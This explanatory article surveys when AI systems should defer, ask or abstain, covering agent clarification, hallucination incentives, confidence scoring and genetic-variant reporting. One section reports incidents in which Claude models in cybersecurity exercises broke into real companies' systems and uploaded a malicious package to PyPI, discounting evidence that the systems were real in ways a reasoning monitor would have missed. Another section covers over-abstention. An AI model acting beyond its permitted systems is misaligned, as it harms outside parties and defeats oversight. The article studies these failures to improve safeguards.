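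In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. The results below come from tasks that required various online tools, and give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent got the information | Goal missing (what to produce) | Input missing (which data to use) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
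| After 10% of the expected actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Asking about the goal helped very little after the first half of the task, and late information about the input left the agent worse off than no information. In Gulati and colleagues' coding tasks, however, learning about a missing constraint after 90% of the expected actions still raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. This contradicts their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than good, though each group had few tasks.

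Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that in everyday use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

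Few of an agent's actions need approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If each question carries a penalty of 4, as a review did in the hospital example, the total would be 392 for asking before every action and 8 for asking only before the two outside changes. Similarly, only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. Developers can require approval for particular tools, such as those that send messages, spend money or delete records, without relying on the agent to detect its own uncertainty.

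Someone also has to decide in advance what the system does if nobody answers. A software agent can usually save its work, report the open question and make no more outside changes, while continuing with steps it can undo. Stopping isn't safe everywhere, as the stalled cars in San Francisco showed. For a car, the better default is to park out of the way of traffic before it gets stuck in a queue. Bryant Walker Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a default that suits a single car may not work for a fleet.

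### Models that discounted signs of a real environment

An agent can also carry on despite good evidence that its situation is not what it was told. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

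In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reasoned that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1% of its actions.

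The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it also found that the model was reckless. Researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

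Reminders also lost their effect quickly. A message restricting the model to the systems named in its task stopped the model in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns came in between. A rule given at the start of a long task may therefore have little influence by the time an unfamiliar situation arises, so the software around the agent should repeat or enforce the rule when the agent is about to act.

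In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with it from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings therefore needs to check both whether they are real and whether it has permission to act there.

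The remaining two incidents show the value of giving a model a working way to end its task. An internal research model looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When Anthropic replayed the incident and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it stopped every time within four turns of finding its target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after its target became unreachable, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outside system.

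Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. In a simulated version built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. These rates are uncertain, because other AI models graded most of the results and the newer models always correctly described the test as simulated. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A reviewer of such a case, whether a person or a model, needs to see the raw evidence as well as the agent's interpretation of it.

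### The case against frequent deferral

The penalties for asking an unnecessary question and for missing a necessary one change as the number of questions grows, because each deferral lengthens the queue for the others and can make the reviewer less careful. A system that treats these penalties as fixed, say at 4 and 100, may therefore defer too often.

Most flags are false alarms when novel inputs are rare, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are consistent with this but don't prove it. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic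 argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The company sells the agent and gains when people let it work alone, but the interruption rates support its point.

A system like that of Mou and colleagues defers less when it estimates that the expert is tired, which leaves fewer people in a position to notice if the estimate or the system's own answers are wrong. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff.

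When reviewers can't see every input, the system should first send those for which a review would reduce the loss most, and these are not always the most unfamiliar. A review's value is the loss from the best alternative minus the loss from deferring. For the ambiguous scan in the hospital example, that value is only 1, because the loss is 10 for abstaining and 9 for deferring. In an emergency where abstaining would mean a loss of 60, the best alternative is to answer, with a loss of 45, so a review is worth 36. The disease that nobody has seen before might have the highest novelty score, yet sending it to a radiologist who must give an answer results in a loss 24 higher than abstaining.

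All these calculations need the reviewer's actual error rate. A hospital can measure it by mixing scans with known diagnoses into the queue, including some that show diseases not on the system's list. If reviewers begin to miss the easy scans, the system is probably sending them too many.

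## Language models, "none of the above" and "I don't know"

A language model taking a multiple-choice test is a classifier whose categories change with every question. If the correct answer is missing from the options, the question is like a novel input, and the model can answer correctly only if "none of the above" is one of the choices. A model that answers in its own words has no list to choose from, but it can still answer when it should write "I don't know".

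### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In one version, "None of the above" replaced the correct option and became the right answer, and in another it replaced a wrong option. They tried to exclude questions where the next-best option would become acceptable once the correct one was removed. For example, if "a fetus" is removed as the answer to a question about an unborn animal, "an embryo" looks close enough. GPT-4o did most of this sorting and agreed with human reviewers on 72% of a sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

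| Model | Original options | "None of the above" replaces a wrong option | "None of the above" replaces the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 85.5% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Claude 3 Haiku must have avoided "None of the above" even when it was correct. Accuracy fell much less in college mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then find that the answer is missing, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. In a study they cite, students also did worse when "none of the above" was the right answer, with the average score falling from 61% to 42%.

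Training can reduce the problem. Llama 3 8B, a small model, chose "None of the above" on 28.5% of the MMLU questions where that was the correct answer. Supervised training on correct worked answers raised this to 49.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the right answer over a wrong one, raised it to 57.7%. Some of the improvement carried over to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the figure rose from 18.2% to 38.9%.

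But the trained model also chose "None of the above" too often. When that answer was wrong, training lowered accuracy on MMLU from 64.1% to 54.7%. The original model had an advantage on these questions because it rarely chose "None of the above" and was mostly choosing among three options. On these figures, preference training raises overall accuracy only if "None of the above" is correct in more than about 24% of the questions that offer it.

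### Picking the least wrong option

A model could fail these questions because it doesn't know the subject. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, controlled for this by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options. The questions came from MMLU and from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, GPT-4o, the best of seven models, chose it 60% of the time on both datasets. Llama 3 70B chose it 23% of the time on MMLU and 25% on MedMCQA. Giving GPT-4o examples where "None of the above" was correct raised its results to 69% and 68%.

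Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model picks the least wrong option without checking whether it is right. Softmax has the same limitation. To test their explanation, they turned each option into a true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options from MMLU but also 27% of the wrong ones, and Llama 3 70B accepted 58% of the wrong ones. On the medical questions, GPT-4o accepted 20% of the wrong options and Llama 3 70B accepted 58%. The true-or-false questions don't contain the phrase "none of the above", so a bias against choosing that phrase can't be the whole explanation.

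In another test, they asked a model to revisit questions it had answered wrongly and select every option it considered correct. On MMLU, GPT-4o's selections included the true answer 90% of the time and its earlier mistake 91% of the time. It had apparently considered both acceptable but ranked them in the wrong order.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a related test, run in September 2026, that gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. This suggests that current models still rely heavily on comparing options, although a question written for four options may have several defensible answers when the options are removed.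 The test did not offer "none of the above", so it doesn't show how often these models would choose it.

### Why grading can reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models continue to make things up after developers have tried to stop them.

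Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One writes "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. If developers choose between models by this score, they will choose the one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the result. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −m. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

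p − (1 − p) × m

To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a chosen confidence t, this has to equal zero at p = t. Solving for m gives:

m = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The model that guessed 40 answers would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstained would still score 60. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with t equal to 1 − c. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where a model should answer if it has any chance of being right.

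Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false statements in the first place. A model begins by learning from a large collection of text how probable different statements are. It can therefore also act as a judge of statements, by accepting those whose probability exceeds a cut-off. If false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated, then approximately:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × error rate as a judge

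Half the statements in the judge's test are true and half are false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning builds on the Good–Turing estimate.

### How well the incentive argument holds up

The grading used in training affects how models behave. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which they trained one version of Qwen3-14B with ordinary grading and another with a penalty for errors, then scored both with penalties. On trivia questions, the version trained with the penalty averaged 0.03 points per question and the other averaged −0.13. This matches the argument's prediction, although the test favoured the version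 trained with the penalty because it used the same kind of scoring as that training.

Human ratings add to the incentive created by grading. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Fixing the benchmarks would not change this preference.

A stronger objection is that models don't respond to incentives as precisely as the formula implies. Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. An ideal test-taker would answer only when it was more than 25% sure if the abstention reward were −0.5, and more than 75% sure if it were +0.5. Yet when models were trained separately with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the share of questions answered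 varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Terven and colleagues describe a mechanism that could contribute to this. In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, which is the same rule multiplied by 1 − t. Training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If none of the responses is an abstention, raising t lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The penalty therefore teaches the model to abstain more often only if the model already abstains sometimes.

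A penalty also can't give a model an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. The argument mainly concerns questions that have an answer the model lacks, and it applies less to questions that nobody could answer as written.

### AbstentionBench and later tests

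In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Any response that didn't answer directly counted as abstaining, whether it asked for the dog's weight or said "I don't know".

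The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions about unknowable facts to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset where patient information was missing. Larger models did no better; versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) abstained at almost the same average rate.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were made from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. Allowing more reasoning generally reduced abstention further. In a separate series of models, the training stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers also reduced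 abstention, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later studies have found similar behaviour. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but fail to report this in their answers. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found the same behaviour in the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B. When the model noted that a premise was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

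Web search can make models more accurate on answerable questions without helping them abstain on unanswerable ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on similar answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 56% to 69%, while correct abstention fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that fall, and the other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average. Abstention improved when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. More reasoning effort had little effect on o4-mini's abstention rate, which was 46.6% at the lowest setting and 45.4% at the highest.

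Newer models can recognize when information is missing but overlook contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six recent models US tax cases and asked for the tax due, or a blank value if the facts didn't settle it. The four models that were accurate on ordinary cases usually abstained when a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, was missing. When a case contained a contradiction, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately, these models abstained at most 15% of the time, and in 63% to 76% of cases they returned the same figure as for the original case without the contradiction.

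When asked separately to check the facts without calculating the tax, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of these contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak then made each system abstain whenever its own check found a contradiction. Across all six models, this raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The answer format allowed only a number or a blank, so a model could not give its best estimate and also mention the conflict.

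### Scoring knowledge and hallucination together

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a penalty into a public ranking of models. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

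hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or abstained on. It differs from selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5. Its hallucination rate is 75% (15 of 20) and its selective risk is 16% (15 of 95). A second model that gets 10 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 70, has a lower hallucination rate of 22% (20 of 90) but a higher selective risk of 67% (20 of 30).

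The table shows some results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025, which are for an earlier generation of models. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures using the formulas.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
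| Hypothetical model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth, with a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to refusing every question. Instructing the models that abstaining was better than a wrong answer was evidently not enough to make them cautious, since all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions. A buyer comparing models should look at accuracy and the share of questions attempted as well as the hallucination rate.

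### Where a confidence score comes from

To abstain at the right times, a system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The estimate that takes the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their geometric mean is about 0.71. This measures how expected the wording was, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true. A correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

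Agreement across samples avoids some of this problem. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread, a quantity called semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −sum of [share of answers × ln(share of answers)] over all meanings

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and two give another answer, it is 0.50, and if they divide equally among five meanings, it is 1.61. The three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 would have revealed its uncertainty. But this method takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, and it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

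A system can also ask the model to assess itself. In a method called P(True), the model sees a proposed answer and judges whether it is true. The score compares the logits for the words "True" and "False", so logits of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 88%. A related score, P(IK), estimates the probability that the model knows the answer. Both scores can be badly calibrated, so developers may need to rescale them using questions with known answers.

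An internal probe is a small classifier that uses the network's internal values, such as its features at the end of the question, to predict whether the answer will be correct. It adds almost no computation per question, but it needs access to the network's internals and labelled examples. For any of these scores, Dong and Shinnou's method can set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate if future questions resemble those used for calibration.

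Zhang and colleagues compared the four types on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. P(True), semantic entropy and probes all separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did. Probes were the most consistent, although semantic entropy did best in some settings. Training a model to be more accurate sometimes damaged its confidence signals, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted after training remained comparatively reliable.

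### Correct answers and answerable questions

A confidence score of this kind estimates whether the answer is right, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the question should have been answered. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured the two separately on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, sorting questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no determinate answer.

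Token-based confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A probe trained to recognize answerable questions separated unanswerable questions from the rest, but gave almost the same score to right and wrong answers. Similarly, one score can't represent both ambiguity and novelty in a classifier.

Wagner used two collections of questions. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often philosophical and look different from the ordinary factual ones. CREPE contains real questions from the website Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for detecting questions that should not get a direct answer:

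| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question, without a language model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Internal probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe's near-perfect result on SelfAware is less impressive than it looks, because a simple classifier that only counted words in the question reached 0.87. On CREPE, where the wording offered few clues, the probe was only moderately good, but token-based confidence was close to useless. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as they answered sound ones.

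Telling a model to look for false assumptions didn't solve this. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. The model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. If a quarter of questions have a false premise, as in CREPE, using the probe this way raises the share of justified challenges from 30% to 50%. Some justified challenges still offered a wrong correction.

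Wagner's full system answers only if the question passes a threshold for answerability and the answer passes another for confidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, he required it to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most half of the wrong answers. The system met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the final test (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a single confidence threshold. A method that merged the two signals into one score kept 13. The experiment supports using both signals, but it is too small to show how best to combine them. Larger models may also be better at assessing themselves.

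### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and filter out its low-confidence answers. Filtering lets a hospital and a quiz app use the same model with different confidence thresholds, whereas a model trained to abstain has one built-in level of caution.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches fairly by making the filter answer the same share of questions as each trained model. They also tested a combination, in which they trained the model only to answer more accurately and then filtered its answers. The error rates below are averages over three models and three sets of factual questions:

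| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with a filter (semantic entropy) | Trained for accuracy, with a filter (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only method that beat a filter on the original model, and Zhang and colleagues traced its advantage to better answers. It was about as good as a filter at choosing what to withhold: the original model had got 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong, compared with 85% for a filter using semantic entropy. Better answers can still lower the error rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. The remaining 70 answers include 16 errors, a rate of 23%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 11 remain and the rate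 falls to 16%.

When paired with a more accurate model, the filter beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The lead and the models were both small, but the result suggests that developers should keep an adjustable threshold unless abstention training beats this combination.

Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. Their "selector" is a separately trained copy of the model that sees a question and a proposed answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They trained it on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on new ones with confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with a calibrated P(True) filter. Four versions of reinforcement learning, which trained the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining,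 gave inconsistent results.

Neither approach carried over well to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those answers wrong. The best reinforcement learning version answered 10.0% and got 48.5% of those wrong. At the chosen thresholds, both scored worse than a system that always abstained. This was partly because the automatic grading rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Correcting the grades in a reviewed sample brought the selector's score closer to zero, but not above it.

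Learning to notice missing information seems to carry over better. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but omitted the initial rate. Each model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had been instructed to abstain when a question was unanswerable. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions across mathematics, history and science, up from 47.0%. Giving the original model the same instruction during the test raised the figure only to 74.8%.

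The choice of training problem mattered, since restoring the missing rate removed the benefit and two other unanswerable problems produced almost no improvement. The payphone problem worked best of those Li and Gu tried, but their method for selecting good examples ranked it 541st of 599, so developers would still need to test several problems. Transfer may have been better because a missing premise is visible in the question itself, whereas the limits of a model's knowledge vary by subject.

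### Over-abstention

A model that abstains too readily withholds useful answers. With UCPO, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15% of the search-engine questions, and 27% of those answers were still wrong. With a threshold of 85%, Terven and colleagues' original filter released two of 2,000 trivia answers. Both were correct, but few people would use a system that answers so rarely. In the tax study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 16.5% of cases that contained all the necessary facts.

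Even a low rate of false abstention can matter if most questions are answerable. Training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem raised its false abstentions from zero to 3.2% of answerable questions and lowered its correct answers from 90.6% to 87.1%. If 200 of 10,000 questions were unanswerable, the trained model would correctly abstain on 78 more of them but correctly answer 343 fewer of the other 9,800. The training would then be worthwhile only if a made-up answer did more than about four times as much harm as losing a correct one. If half the questions were unanswerable, as nearly half are in Li and Gu's test, the model would gain far more correct abstentions than it lost correct answers.

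## What a report of an unfamiliar input should say

When a system abstains or flags an input as novel, someone has to read the result and decide what to do next. Genetic laboratories have faced this problem for decades with variants of uncertain significance (VUSs), and for most of that time each set its own rules for when to report one. In July 2026, ACMG announced common, voluntary guidance by Mighton and colleagues for all types of inherited-variant testing (ACMG, 2026).

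### When to report an uncertain variant

Whether to report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) depends mainly on why the person was tested. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting a VUS when symptoms prompted the test and the variant is relevant to those symptoms. They generally advise against reporting one when the person is healthy, such as when screening the public for cancer risk or sequencing the DNA of newborns with no signs of illness. A family history that strongly suggests a genetic disease can justify reporting a relevant VUS even without symptoms.

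The main reason is the prior probability, the chance that a variant causes disease before anyone weighs the evidence about it. The points system described earlier shows how much this matters. Three points of evidence multiply the odds by 9 and five points by 39, whoever the person is, but the resulting probabilities differ widely:

| Starting probability | With 3 points | With 5 points |
|---|---|---|
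| 25% (some single-gene disorders) | 75% | 93% |
| 10% (the standard assumption) | 50% | 81% |
| 1% (a healthy person) | 8% | 28% |

In a healthy person, even a genetic variant at the top of the "uncertain significance" range is more likely to be harmless than not. *Germline genomic testing to assess the suitability of stem cell donors* notes that each person has about 50 variants that the scientific literature describes as pathogenic, often for severe childhood conditions that a healthy adult does not have.

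Reporting a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) to a patient with symptoms can also help the laboratory learn whether the variant causes disease. Many disease-causing variants occur in only one family, so the laboratory may be unable to gather the missing evidence unless it tells that family's doctor about the variant.

When a test covers thousands of genes, Mighton and colleagues advise laboratories to leave out variants of uncertain significance (VUSs) that poorly match the patient's symptoms, or to give them less prominence. Some VUSs are in genes of uncertain significance, which are not yet established as a cause of any disease. A laboratory should report such a VUS if the gene is a strong candidate and there is evidence that the variant itself may be causing disease, for instance that neither parent has it. The report should make clear that the gene's link to disease is also unproven.

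British laboratories are more cautious. They consider reporting a variant of uncertain significance only if it already has strong supporting evidence and further evidence might reclassify it as likely pathogenic (Izatt, 2025, *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic*).

Besides prior probability, it matters whether someone can check the result or act on it. Some diseases occur only when a child inherits an altered copy of a gene from each parent. If one partner in a couple has a pathogenic variant in such a gene and the other has a VUS in the same gene, the VUS is no more likely to be pathogenic than any other VUS in a healthy person. Mighton and colleagues still allow laboratories to report it if it is VUS-high, because few couples are in this position and doctors can offer them further tests. They make similar exceptions for severe drug reactions, for conditions where doctors can do a lot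 to help, and for newborns when another test can confirm the disease. The person tested must also receive an explanation beforehand, give explicit consent and have access to genetic counselling.

### What laboratories should include

About a third of reports from tests of many genes contain a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). To help doctors decide which ones deserve attention, Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend naming the subclass (VUS-low, VUS-mid or VUS-high) and explaining the term. Laboratories can move unlikely variants to a supplement. They can also leave out VUS-low variants when the test is unlikely to find a cause and follow-up is unlikely to produce more evidence, as in most testing for inherited cancer risk.

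The report should also name the evidence that would settle the classification. For example, if testing a patient's parents could move a variant from uncertain significance to pathogenic, the laboratory should recommend the test and ask the doctor to send back the result. Laboratories should share their findings in ClinVar, even for variants they leave out of the patient's report.

Laboratories can't always update every old report when classifications change. Mighton and colleagues give the highest priority to unexpected changes, such as a pathogenic variant that becomes a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Next come VUSs that become benign or pathogenic. A change from likely pathogenic to pathogenic matters least, and probably less than a move between VUS-low and VUS-high.

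### Patients want more uncertain results

Mighton and colleagues tested their proposals in a survey of 828 people in 43 countries, which ran from June to November 2024. The respondents included 346 laboratory staff, 393 clinicians and 36 patients or representatives of patient organizations. The table shows the share of each group that supported some of the proposals:

| Proposal | Laboratory staff | Clinicians | Patient group |
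|---|---|---|---|
| Report VUSs related to symptoms or family history | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| Do not report VUSs in population screening | 78% | 67% | 28% |
| Do not report VUSs in newborn screening without signs of illness | 86% | 75% | 33% |
| Leave out VUS-low variants to reduce attention to unlikely causes | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| Send an update after every change of VUS subclass | 6% | 21% | 64% |

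The groups agreed about patients with symptoms but disagreed about healthy people and about how much detail to pass on. The 36 members of the patient group joined through advocacy organizations and were unusually engaged, so their answers may not represent most people who take genetic tests. But laboratory staff have an interest in the outcome too, because each variant of uncertain significance they report can create more work for them.

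The case for reporting less is that most genetic variants of uncertain significance (VUSs) that are reclassified move towards benign, while a report can cause worry, use up appointments and lead to the wrong treatment. *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties* describes German focus groups on newborn screening in which health professionals opposed reporting VUSs because they expected misunderstandings among doctors and distress among parents.

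But a person who never hears about a variant can't ask for further tests or tell relatives. Mighton and colleagues acknowledge the demand for detailed results and suggest that laboratories could, in rare cases, let healthy people choose to receive them. They consider this impractical for most tests because it would require extensive counselling. A mother in the German study wanted to hear about a VUS only if its meaning later became known. This would spare parents most uncertain results, but the laboratory would have to keep records and be able to find the family years later.

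### How people misread uncertain results

Guidelines say that a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) should not determine treatment, but it may influence some patients' choice of surgery. In *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 326 patients at one Florida centre who had cancer in one breast and could have had a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons removed both breasts in 25% of patients with a VUS (23 of 91) and 15% of those with a negative test (35 of 235). After adjustment for age, cancer stage, family history and other factors, the odds of having both breasts removed instead of a lumpectomy were 2.2 times as high with a VUS as with a negative test (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4), so the true effect could be small.

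The records did not establish why each patient chose an operation, so the study doesn't show that patients or surgeons misunderstood the result. The timing of the genetic test also varied, and some results may have come too late to influence the choice. Nunez and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Kurian and others that found no such effect.

*Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer* compares 34 patients whose variant of uncertain significance (VUS) result was available before surgery with 69 whose VUS result was not. The two groups had similar rates of breast-conserving surgery and mastectomy, although with so few patients the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* suggests that the conflicting findings may reflect differences in counselling and access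 to genetic experts.

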